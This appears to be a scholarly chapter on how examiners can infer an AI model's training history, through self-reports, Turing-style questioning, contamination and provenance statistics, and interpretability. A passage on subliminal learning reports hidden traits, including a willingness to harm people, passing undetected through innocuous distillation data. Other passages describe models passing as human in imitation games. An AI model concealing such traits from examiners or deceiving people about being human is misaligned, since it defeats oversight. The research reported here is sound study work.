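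A language model's account of its training may be an answer that its developer trained it to give or included in instructions that the user cannot see. The model may also have learned to imitate other models' descriptions of themselves, which are now common on the web. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it often introduced itself as ChatGPT. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer reported that it did so in five of eight attempts. Some people therefore suspected that DeepSeek had trained V3 on ChatGPT's answers, but web pages that quote ChatGPT could have had the same effect.

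Such mistakes are not unusual. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), Kun Li and colleagues tested 27 language models and found identity confusion in seven. After comparing the models' outputs, they concluded that the confusion came from hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, rather than from one model having copied another.

To calculate how strongly a false name suggests distillation, an examiner would need to know how often models distilled from ChatGPT make this mistake and how often other models do. Seven out of 27 is not enough for that calculation. If the rates were 60 and 30 per cent, the name "ChatGPT" would double the odds of distillation, raising a probability of 0.3 to about 0.46. The right name would be weak evidence against distillation, because a developer can easily train a distilled model to give its new name.

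Models can sometimes describe the effects of their training accurately. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of risky economic choices that never described the choices as risky. When they asked the model about itself, it described itself as inclined to take risks. Models they trained to write insecure computer code also tended to report that their code was insecure. The models were not simply repeating descriptions from this training, because it contained none.

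These reports described the models' current behaviour, and the researchers could connect them to particular training examples because they had chosen the examples. A model that had learned the same preference for risk from different examples might describe itself in the same words, and an exact copy of the original model would do so with the same probability. If an examiner didn't know where one of these models came from, its remark about risk might still help predict its next choice. To infer how the model had been trained, the examiner would also need to know which kinds of training produce models that take risks and describe themselves this way.

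## Questions and tests meant to reveal experience of the world

An examiner who cannot rely on a system's account of its past could instead ask questions whose answers might show traces of that past. For example, most people can quickly say whether freshly baked bread smells nicer than a newly mown lawn, because they have smelled both. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French accepted Turing's claim that any machine that passed the imitation game would be intelligent, but held that the game would always expose a computer that had not experienced the world as people do. If he was right, only a machine that had lived something very like a human life could pass a well-run test.

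### French's questions

French called his questions "subcognitive" because they draw on associations that people build up largely without noticing. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) asks for ratings from 1 to 10 of "Flugly" as a name for a glamorous Hollywood actress, for an accountant in a film with the comedian W. C. Fields, or for a child's teddy bear, and of banana peels, coconut shells and radios as musical instruments. He expects most people to find Flugly awful for the actress, good for the accountant and fine for the bear, partly because it sounds like "fluffy" and "cuddly". He argues that nobody could program in all the answers, especially when the interrogator can make up new words.

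The interrogator first puts the questions to a large random sample of the population that the human player will come from. The distribution of their answers is the "human subcognitive profile". She then asks both players the same questions and judges the human to be the one whose answers are statistically closer to the profile.

This rule could go wrong if the interrogator measured closeness only by distance from the average. Suppose people's ratings of a smell have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. The squared distance of a person's rating from the mean would average 4, while a machine that always answered 8 would have a squared distance of 1. Over many such questions, the machine would look more human than most people. The interrogator would also have to check whether the answers vary as a real person's do.

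French also proposes small experiments on the body. In one, a person presses their palms together, folds down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and tries to separate the other pairs of fingertips one at a time. The ring fingers will not separate. He also asks whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like cold soup or like a foot waking up after being asleep, and everyone he asked chose the foot. He suggests flashing letters on a screen where a person's blind spot should be, to see whether the witness misses them.

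These experiments mostly test the body a witness has now. A new robot with tendons like ours would find that its ring fingers stuck together, while a person who had lost a hand could not do the experiment. The ratings are better evidence of past experience because they depend on what the witness has learned. But French accepts that people from other cultures, or with disabilities, might also fail his test. Failing it therefore shows only that a witness's answers differ from those of the people in the sample, not that it hasn't lived a human life.

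### Turney's word counts

The computer scientist Peter Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a program without a body could answer such questions by counting words. His program, PMI-IR, used the AltaVista search engine, which covered about 350 million web pages. To rate coconut shells as musical instruments, it calculated

score = pages with "musical instruments" near "coconut shells" / pages with "coconut shells",

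where "near" meant within ten words. For Flugly, Turney searched for words beginning with "Flu", and used "glamorous", "movie" and "teddy" to restrict the search to relevant pages. He turned each set of scores into ratings by giving the lowest a 1 and the highest a 10. He fixed the method in advance and allowed himself one attempt at each question.

| Item rated | Matching pages / all pages for the item | Rating |
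|---|---|---|
| Flugly for an actress | 1 / 12,216 | 1 |
| Flugly for an accountant | 4 / 21,682 | 2 |
| Flugly for a teddy bear | 421 / 508,833 | 10 |
| Banana peels as instruments | 1 / 2,998 | 1 |
| Coconut shells as instruments | 5 / 1,880 | 10 |
| Radios as instruments | 1,253 / 1,006,207 | 4 |

The order of the Flugly ratings agrees with French's own, and an informal survey suggested to Turney that all the answers were human-like. But some of the ratings rest on very little evidence. The actress's rating came from a single page about a milk advertisement, which matched because it contained the word "Fluid". The scale also guaranteed a 1 and a 10 in each set, whatever the counts were. In a separate question about smells, newly cut grass and fresh bread scored 10 and the ocean 7, while a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor both got 5, the default when the program found no evidence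 either way.

French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried PMI-IR on other questions. They asked 26 students to rate lawyers as various things, and the students thought lawyers were most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. PMI-IR gave slimeballs its lowest rating, 1.06, and rated bastards about the same as kangaroos. French and Labiouse also had it rate ten men's and ten women's first names as names for a father and then for a mother. The two sets of ratings had a 0.99 correlation, and "John" was rated highest in both. Pages that mention fathers usually mention mothers too, so counting nearby words doesn't distinguish the two.

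This shows only that PMI-IR was a poor way of learning from text. The necessary information can still be in the text, since learning from books that mothers are women doesn't require a body. A better example from the same reply is a banana split as medicine. The two rarely appear together in print, but people can remember being given ice cream after having their tonsils out. But a program that had read about tonsils and ice cream might make the connection without finding a page about banana splits as medicine.

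French and Labiouse add that an interrogator could try her questions on the program beforehand and keep only those it got wrong. That would be a good way to catch PMI-IR, but another program with no more experience of the world might answer the same questions correctly. To infer a lack of experience, the interrogator would need questions that inexperienced systems in general get wrong.

### Language models on colour, sound and touch

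Language models learn much more from text than PMI-IR did. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) compared similarity judgments from several GPT models with human ratings. The researchers asked each model ten times how similar two stimuli were and averaged the answers. The models worked from written descriptions rather than sights and sounds.

The highest correlations with human judgements were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.89 for colours. They were lower for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and timbre (0.42), the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note. A low correlation doesn't always mean that a model lacks something people have, because people may disagree with each other. Agreement among the human raters was 0.90 for pitch but only 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 did about as well as could be expected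 on both. High correlations for pitch and loudness may also be easier to achieve if a model can compare frequencies or decibels as numbers.

GPT-4's training included images, but its improvement over the other models was not especially large for colour. An examiner who used these colour judgements to check whether a model had learned from pictures might therefore have missed that GPT-4 had.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025) did find such signs. Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models from OpenAI and Google with people's ratings of about 4,400 words. The ratings included how emotionally arousing a word is, how much people experience what it names by touch or smell, and how much they use their hands or feet to interact with it. The models matched people best on the ratings unrelated to the senses or movement,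 less well on the senses, and worst on movement. Models that had also trained on images were closer to people on ratings related to vision.

Xu's results give some support to a weaker version of French's claim. Questions about touch and movement might distinguish a person from one of these models, and questions about vision might help distinguish models with different training. But an examiner would first have to test models whose training was known. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the differences may now be smaller.

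Verbal tests can miss differences in experience, even between people. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper reported in 1992 that people with red-green colour blindness judged the similarity of named colours much as other people do, but their judgements differed more from other people's when they saw the colours themselves. They had presumably learned from others how the colour names are related. An examiner who used only names could easily conclude that they had seen the same colours as everyone else.

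### What remains of French's claim

French later came close to accepting that a machine could learn from other people's experience. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), he imagines a machine with recordings of everything you have said, read, seen and heard, and similar recordings from perhaps millions of other people. He asks whether it is so far-fetched that the machine could use them to build a network of associations like yours and pass the test. Researchers had already recorded about 85 per cent of one child's waking life from birth to age three, in some 200,000 hours of audio and video.

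He also recognises that publishing a question can make it useless as a test. He writes that somebody may already have put the result of the finger experiment on the web, or may do so after reading his article. His papers give the answer, and a language model's training data may include them. The interrogator would need an experiment that nobody had described and whose result a machine could not work out from information about anatomy.

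Later the same year, French still predicted in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012) that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future, because there would always be thousands of other quirks to ask about. As in 2000, he did not think that failing on such quirks showed a lack of intelligence. He pointed out that an unmarried priest can give useful advice about marriage after years of talking to married people, and that a computer might discuss pain in the same second-hand way.

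If a machine did pass with the help of those recordings, the interrogator could reasonably infer that somebody had lived a human life, but not that the machine had. Davidson found the same difficulty with knowledge of English. French's argument also fails as a strict entailment, because Swampman would rate Flugly exactly as Davidson would and find that his ring fingers stuck together. The argument still supports a claim about probability, which is stronger when a machine fails than when it passes. Badly wrong answers about touch and movement may be good evidence that a system learned differently from the people in the sample. A system could give good answers because it had experience, had enough text about other people's experience, or was copied from a system that had either.

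### Recent imitation games

Judges in recent imitation games have mostly not followed French's procedure. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen report that interrogators in their UC San Diego games most often made small talk. The players were students and people recruited online, and the conversations lasted five minutes. GPT-4.5 passed for the person more often than the real people did, provided it had the persona of a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

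GPT-4.5 had not lived a human life, so passing these games does not require one. French could reply that the interrogators did not question it hard enough. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". An ordinary person chatting to a model may have no reason to doubt it, while an expert looks for specific weaknesses. Rapaport therefore thinks it is more useful to ask whether a system consistently passes many such tests with many judges than whether it has passed "the" Turing test.

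More time can help people identify the machine. In *The Imitation Game According to Turing* (2025), Sharon Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and all but one of their participants correctly identified GPT-4 Turbo. But they tested a different model from Jones and Bergen's, so the longer games may not fully explain the difference in results.

The Finnish judges had no time limit either, and their games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but they still did no better than chance. According to *Cultural Competence in Context*, the model, ChatGPT 5.2, wrote its own instructions for playing a Finn, and the software prompted it to match the length of the human player's answers. After each question, the judges said which player they thought was human and why. Of these 178 judgements, 66 were correct, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided.

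The judges' reasons provide a rough check on French's idea. The researchers scored each kind of reason by subtracting incorrect judgements from correct ones and dividing by the total, so a score of 0 is chance. Judgements based on signs that a player could sense the physical world or had been in a particular situation scored 0. This is weak evidence against French, because there were only 14 such judgements and the judges made up their questions without a prepared profile. Judges did slightly better (0.14) when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes. They did better still (0.29) when they looked for known features of language models, though that result was not quite statistically significant.

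Judges did worst (−0.35) when they relied on language. Sixteen of them took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and only two of their 23 judgements on that basis were correct. One judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. One player said not to worry so much about what other people think, and the other recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge picked the first player as the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb, but that player was the model. In earlier games between human players, language had been the most reliable way to catch an outsider, because a person usually learns a group's way of speaking by spending time with its members. A language model can learn it from text, so the same clue is now much weaker evidence of the speaker's past.

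French's approach may work better with judges who share a demanding physical activity. *Cultural Competence in Context* also describes a 2025 imitation game on rock climbing by Otto Segersven and Ilkka Arminen. The model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A human who had only read about climbing might fail for the same reason. Such a test could expose a lack of climbing experience in a person or a machine, but a better model might pass by learning from what climbers write about fear.

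### Harnad's hierarchy

French thought that an interrogator could tell from typed answers, without seeing the players, whether they had bodies. Harnad disagreed. He treats the pen-pal test as one step in a hierarchy in which each full test requires the system to be indistinguishable from a human being in more ways. The descriptions in the second column are his, and the third column applies them to the system's history.

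| Level | What must match a person | What remains open about the past |
|---|---|---|
| t1 ("toy") | Only a fragment of human ability, such as playing chess | Nearly everything |
| T2 (pen-pal) | Written exchange, for a lifetime | Whether the system ever dealt with the things it writes about |
| T3 (robotic) | T2, and all outward dealings with people and objects | Whether it acquired its skills by practice or received them ready-made |
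| T4 (internal) | T3, and the internal workings, including those of the brain | Whether it grew up or somebody built it |
| T5 (physical) | Every physical respect | The same |

Harnad argues that a fragment of human ability can be produced in more ways than the whole of it, so each step towards the whole should rule out some explanations of how a candidate works. He settles on T3. He thinks T2 is too weak because words need a connection with things, and a system that only exchanges symbols has no such connection of its own. He thinks T4 and T5 require too much, because we don't scan our friends' brains before deciding that they have minds, and we don't know which details of the brain matter.

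His hierarchy is meant to test for minds, and for that purpose he considers it irrelevant whether a candidate is natural or man-made. One of his own examples shows that passing even the highest levels reveals little about a candidate's origin. In it, you learn that engineers built nine of your close friends, whom you have known for forty years without suspecting this. Three pass only T3, three also pass T4, and three pass T5, with bodies made of real biological molecules and physically just like other people's.

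Harnad's recent remarks about language models do appeal to how the models learned. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a blog exchange with two chatbots, he says that models "cheat", using crib notes from a "Big Gulp" of text by countless people whose own words were connected with the world. He suggests that people are easily taken in because we have "no cheater protections". Since language evolved, humans had never met anything except another human that came close to passing T2 or T3. For most of human history, fluent conversation was good evidence that a speaker had grown up among people and things. It became weaker evidence once machines could learn to converse from what people had written. Harnad knows that the models learned this way because he knows how developers build them.

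### Present contact with things

Davidson wanted interrogators to see which things in the world prompt a machine's replies. They could go further by changing those things themselves. Suppose an examiner repeatedly shows a robot an object, choosing its colour at random from eight each time, and asks the robot to name the colour. If the robot were guessing, its chance of being right ten times in a row would be one in 8^10, or about one in a billion. Ten correct answers in a row would therefore be excellent evidence that the object's colour affects the robot's answers.

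Such a test could partly settle the pen-pal case, because a machine that receives only text cannot know which object the examiner has just picked up, however much it has read about colours. But the test doesn't show that the robot recognises colours by itself, since a person watching through its camera might be sending the answers. The examiner could rule this out by cutting off outside communication. Even then, as with Harnad's blue object, the test would not show how the robot had learned the colour names.

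Tests of physical skill have the same problem. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI described Dactyl, a system that used a human-like robot hand to turn a block until a chosen side faced the right way. Its control program had learned entirely in simulation and could already do the task when it first controlled the real hand. Someone watching the hand might easily suppose that it had practised for a long time with real blocks.

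Swampman, too, could name the colour of a cup, catch a ball and describe how cola feels in his mouth without practice. He would meet T5, Harnad's physical standard, as soon as he formed, because his body matches Davidson's in every respect that the standard covers.

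## Statistical tests for what a model was trained on

Dactyl's movements gave no sign of where it had practised, but a model's text can contain specific traces of its training. Each step of pretraining makes the next token in some passage slightly more probable, so a model tends to give passages from its training data a higher probability than it otherwise would. The effect of a single passage is often tiny, but it is larger if the passage appeared many times or late in training.

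It is hard to know how a model would have behaved without a particular text in its training data. A sentence may be easy for a model to predict because it was in the training data, because hundreds of similar sentences were, or because its wording is generic. The most reliable tests avoid this problem by checking for the outcome of a random choice, which a model is very unlikely to match unless that outcome somehow influenced its training.

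### Strings that nobody could guess

A website owner who suspects that developers train models on her pages could add a random twenty-digit number to one page. Researchers call such a string a canary. If someone later gives a model the first ten digits, its chance of guessing the other ten is one in 10 billion. General skill doesn't improve those odds, because the digits follow no pattern.

A model may also retain a faint trace of a canary that it cannot recite. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, describe a test that can detect this. A news publisher adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. It later compares the probability that a model gives the real identifier with the probabilities it gives the alternatives. If the model's training did not depend on the publisher's choice, the real identifier is no more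 likely to come near the top than any other. If the publisher treats any of the top *k* places as a sign of training, then

probability of a false alarm ≤ k / N,

where N is the number of possible identifiers. With a billion identifiers and *k* = 1,000, the limit is one in a million.

An examiner who wants to compare how likely a result is under two possible training histories usually has to test many models with known histories first. The publisher can skip half of this work because it made the random choice itself, so it already knows how improbable the result would be without training.

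Zhang and colleagues also accept the recital of a long passage as proof that a model was trained on it, because they assume a model would almost never produce one by chance. An examiner can run this test in ordinary conversation. If a model continued Turing's sonnet examination word for word up to the mention of Mr Pickwick, the examiner could conclude that the passage was in its training data. But the passage might have come from Turing's paper, from a textbook that quotes it, or from the answers of another model that had memorised it. A copy of the model's weights would also recite the passage.

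### The order of the questions

Most published tests contain no canary, but the order of their questions can serve the same purpose. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, calculate the probability that a model gives to a whole file of test questions in its published order. They then shuffle the questions *m* times and calculate the probability of each shuffled file. The result is

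p = (1 + number of shuffles with a higher probability than the published order) / (m + 1).

If none of 99 shuffles has a higher probability, p is 0.01, the lowest value that 99 shuffles can give. If four do, p is 0.05.

The test is valid if every order of the questions was equally likely before publication, a property called exchangeability. A model that never trained on the file then has a one in 100 chance of assigning the published order a higher probability than each of 99 random shuffles. The assumption fails if the authors numbered the questions, sorted them by difficulty or grouped similar ones, because a good model may assign a tidy order a higher probability without having trained on it. Oren and colleagues urge authors to shuffle their questions before release and to say so. For existing tests, they ran the same check on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical text. A low p-value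 for that model would have suggested that the file violated the assumption.

The simple version needs a huge number of shuffles to produce a very small p. The researchers therefore devised a version that divides the file into blocks, such as 50 blocks of 20 questions, and shuffles the questions within each block. It measures how far the published order scores above the average shuffle in each block, then uses a standard statistical test of whether the average difference is greater than zero. A small difference can produce a very low p if it appears in most blocks.

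To measure this version's sensitivity, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20.2 billion tokens, including ten test sets they had inserted. The test missed all three sets that appeared only once, with p between 0.16 and 0.48. For sets that appeared ten times or more, p was never above 2 × 10^-11. In further trials, the threshold for detection was around four copies.

They also tested four public models on eight benchmarks. The strongest sign of contamination was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. With about thirty results, there was roughly a 3 per cent chance that at least one would be that low by luck, so this result is suggestive but not conclusive.

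### Whether one document was in the training data

A membership inference test is a way to judge whether a model was trained on a particular document. The simplest kind scores how well the model predicts the document and classifies it as training data if that score is above some threshold. Researchers often grade these tests by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen document from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

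In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried these tests on large language models with up to 12 billion weights and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. The paper gives two reasons. Developers train on an enormous amount of text and go through it only a few times, so each document has little effect. The boundary between documents inside and outside the training data is also blurred. If a model trained on forty news reports that quote a speech, it may predict the transcript well even though the transcript was not in its data.

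Later work supports this result. *CheckMIABench* (2026) took models partway through training and compared documents they had already been trained on with documents the run had not yet reached. Methods that looked only at the documents could not tell the two groups apart, so the comparison was fair. None of the membership tests had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) gave the tester many extra models trained for comparison, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions.

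Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that testing many documents together can help. Averaging over many documents makes a small difference in scores easier to detect. If scores have the same bell-shaped spread inside and outside the training data, an AUC of 0.51 means the two averages differ by only about 0.035 standard deviations. But the average score of 10,000 independent training documents would be about 3.5 standard errors above the average expected for outside documents, which is strong evidence.

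This works only if the tester knows what average to expect from documents outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody outside the company can know this for a commercial model. A tester could measure it directly by training the same model many times without the suspect documents, but the training data is secret and the cost would be prohibitive. Many researchers have instead used documents written after the model's training ended. These differ from the older documents in subject and date, as well as in whether the model was trained on them, so a test that separates the two groups may only be detecting their age.

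Unpublished drafts of the suspect documents are a closer match, but once a newspaper publishes an article, other sites may quote it. A model could then predict the published version better than the draft without training on the article itself.

Zhang and colleagues also construct an example in which testing comparison documents gives no information about the risk of a false accusation. Suppose half of all training runs without a certain document would, by chance, produce a model that predicts it suspiciously well, but no run would do this for the comparison documents. A tester would see no false alarms on the comparison documents, yet the test would wrongly accuse half of the models that had not trained on the document.

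Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) say that their method, presented in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, does limit the expected share of accusations that are false. Any such guarantee needs some assumption about how documents outside the training data would score, and a tester using it on a commercial model would have to defend that assumption. The test of question order avoids this problem if the questions were shuffled before release, because the published order is then a random choice, like the publisher's identifier.

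### Old questions and new ones

A model that trained on a set of test questions might have done just as well without them. Testers can investigate this by writing new questions of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and compared models' scores on the two sets.

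Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems, while many of the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that gave the old problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the old problems. But all the models could solve many problems they had never seen.

For example, a model that scores 80 per cent on the old questions and 72 per cent on the new ones probably recalled some of the old answers. Most of its success doesn't depend on having seen those exact questions. It may still depend on thousands of similar exercises, a human teacher's explanations or another model's answers, and the comparison can't distinguish between these.

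The new questions must also be no harder than the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new version of a well-known image recognition test and found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to developers fitting their models too closely to the old test. A tester can look for a difference in difficulty by giving both sets to people, or to a model trained before either set existed.

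### Whether one model descends from another

A model that solves the new problems may have inherited its ability from another model, since developers often fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further for a shorter period. The similarity of two models' answers can be a misleading sign of whether one was derived from the other. CodeLlama is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, but Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than did those of Amber, which was trained independently.

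In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) try to allow for coincidental similarity by using other models as controls. They give short random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and the controls, and count how often the suspect's next token matches each of the others'. In an invented example, the suspect matches the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 540. If the true rates of agreement were equal, the chance of a lead at least this large would be about 0.00015. The researchers require a significant lead over every control, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

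In trials on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the models the test identified as descendants really were descendants, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all the descendants. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models with several possible ancestors. It aims to produce a short list that contains all the true ancestors with a stated level of confidence.

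The small p in the example shows only that the suspect is unusually similar to its possible parent. Two medical models might agree more with each other than with any general-purpose control because they trained on the same textbooks. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and choosing controls from the same field reduces it. A distilled model might also match its teacher closely enough to look like a fine-tuned version of it.

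*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific test, based on the order of the training data. Developers usually shuffle this data, and models memorise later passages slightly better than earlier ones. The test takes passages from the possible parent's training data and checks whether the suspect gives higher probabilities to those that came later in training. A model trained separately on the same passages in a different random order should show no such pattern.

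The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but the tester can use many passages. A correlation of 0.01 across a million passages is about ten standard errors from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned models and obtained a p-value of about 10^-8 or less for all but six. Their behavioural test also gave good reason to correct the documentation of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model. They found that the model had probably trained on a different version of its dataset from the one the documentation named (p = 10^-60).

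Statistical tests can also check whether a suspect model descends from another model using only text that the suspect has already produced. One method counts phrases that the text shares with successive parts of the possible parent's training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another repeats the last part of the possible parent's training with the data in new random orders, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained versions do. In a trial of this second method on a model with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.0014, although the results varied widely because there were only two comparison models.

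The tests by Zhu and colleagues go beyond behaviour and compare the two models' weights. A layer of a neural network contains thousands of units, and a developer could rearrange them, together with their connections, without changing any answer. Because the starting weights are random, nothing makes unit 17 in one model resemble unit 17 in another that started separately. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using each only once. If units consistently pair with those of the same number, the models almost certainly share a starting point.

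The researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Their method still worked on Llemma, which had 750 billion tokens of further training after Llama 2. Someone could hide a model's descent from this test by rearranging the model's units, so the researchers also devised a test that allows for this, though it lacks the same mathematical guarantee.

A distilled model that started from its own random weights counts as independent in these tests, even if it learned everything from another model's answers. The tests are meant to find shared starting weights, so this classification is correct for their purpose. But the word "independent" could badly mislead an investigator who wants to know where a model's knowledge came from.

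### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody would notice in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. After this training, the second model named owls as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent.

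Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the two models' shared starting weights. The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the first model chooses. Training the second model to reproduce those choices moves its weights in a similar direction, which changes its other answers too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that the effect requires the same starting weights, and notes that shuffling the numbers destroys it.

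If that were always true, a transferred trait would be evidence that the two models were related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between the OLMo and Qwen families, which supports this idea. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a weak effect across families. After training on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen model, a Llama model named cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before. A Qwen model with the same training did so in 57 to 80 per cent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) concludes that transfer doesn't require the two models to share starting weights, training data or architecture, based on experiments on models that had no training after pretraining. Transfer seems to be much stronger between related models, but an examiner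 can't infer that two models are related from the trait alone.

The effect may also depend on how developers train the second model and how examiners question it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* disputes that LoRA is necessary. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a model mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent when the researchers removed them. The rate before training was 9 per cent, so an examiner who used no opening instructions could easily have missed the change.

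Abilities can pass between models in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a model that was trained to count letters and then answered a set of general instructions. Another copy of the original model, trained on those answers, improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points, or by 32.5 points when training could change only some of the weights. A control copy, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, did not improve. Someone who read the improved copy's training data might find no examples of counting letters, because the improvement depended on which model had written the answers.

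A teacher model can influence a student's behaviour even through correct answers to ordinary questions. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of a model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. They then trained each student on one version's correct answers to the same set of science and reasoning questions. The students were built on other models, some from the teacher's family and some from different families. Students of the more cautious teacher generally became more cautious themselves, although the effect was weaker with teachers from a second family. In one pair, the students avoided harm in 59 and 31 per cent of test scenarios but scored 56 and 58 per cent on new science questions. An examiner who asked only about science would have had little chance of telling which teacher each student had.

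### What the results establish

Most of these tests need more than a conversation with the model.

| Test | What the tester needs | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Recital of a random string | A string planted before training, and the model's replies | Text containing the string influenced this model's training or an ancestor's |
| Order of the questions | The published file, and the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies | The file was in the training data in that order |
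| Membership of one document | Usually probabilities, and a fair set of outside documents | Usually very little |
| Old and new questions | Ordinary answers, and new questions of equal difficulty | Recall contributed to the old score |
| Next-token agreement | Many short replies, a possible parent and control models | The models are unusually similar, perhaps through descent |
| Order of training | The possible parent's training order, and probabilities or a lot of text | The suspect depends on that particular training run |
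| Matching units | The weights of both models | The models share a starting point |

Many chat services don't reveal the probabilities that some of these tests require. A tester can sometimes estimate them from repeated replies, and Kuditipudi and colleagues got useful results from a single reply per query. For membership tests, *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier text-only methods did much worse than those using probabilities. It proposes a text-only method that comes close to some of the probability-based ones, but matching them doesn't solve the problem of false alarms.

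A positive result usually establishes only one part of what a model was trained on. The planted test sets in the experiment by Oren and colleagues made up about 20 million of the model's 20.2 billion training tokens. A tester who detected all of them would have identified about a thousandth of its training data, but wouldn't have known where the model learned to write English or whether its test scores depended on the planted sets. To connect an answer with the documents that influenced it, a tester needs to know the rest of the training data.

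A negative result is hard to interpret unless the tester knows how often the test detects a file that was in the training data. If a test gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time and detects a single copy of a file only 10 per cent of the time, a negative result multiplies the odds of a single copy by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. If it detects ten copies 99 per cent of the time, a negative result divides the odds of ten copies by 95. Oren and colleagues could therefore conclude that most of the benchmarks had probably not appeared more than two to ten times in the public models' training data, but they could not rule out a single copy. Their test would also miss a model that had learned the same questions in a different order, or from another model trained on them.

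## What the inside of a system shows about its past

Someone who has a model's weights can study how it produces an answer as well as the answer itself. They can record the activity of the network's units as it runs. They can also delete or replace some of that activity to see whether the answer changes, which researchers call ablation. If removing one part ruins the answers and removing everything else leaves them intact, that part probably produces them. The most complete results come from networks that do a single small task.

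### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. In modular addition the numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it started getting nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

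An examiner who did not know which pairs the network had trained on could not tell from the finished network's answers whether it was adding or had memorised every sum. Shieber's storage argument would not help, because a table of 12,769 answers takes up very little space.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights. The network places each number on a circle, with the number *n* at an angle of *wn*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a fixed whole number. It then combines the positions of the two numbers, *a* and *b*, using the identities

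cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

This gives the position of the sum on the circle. Finally, the network scores each possible answer *c* by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

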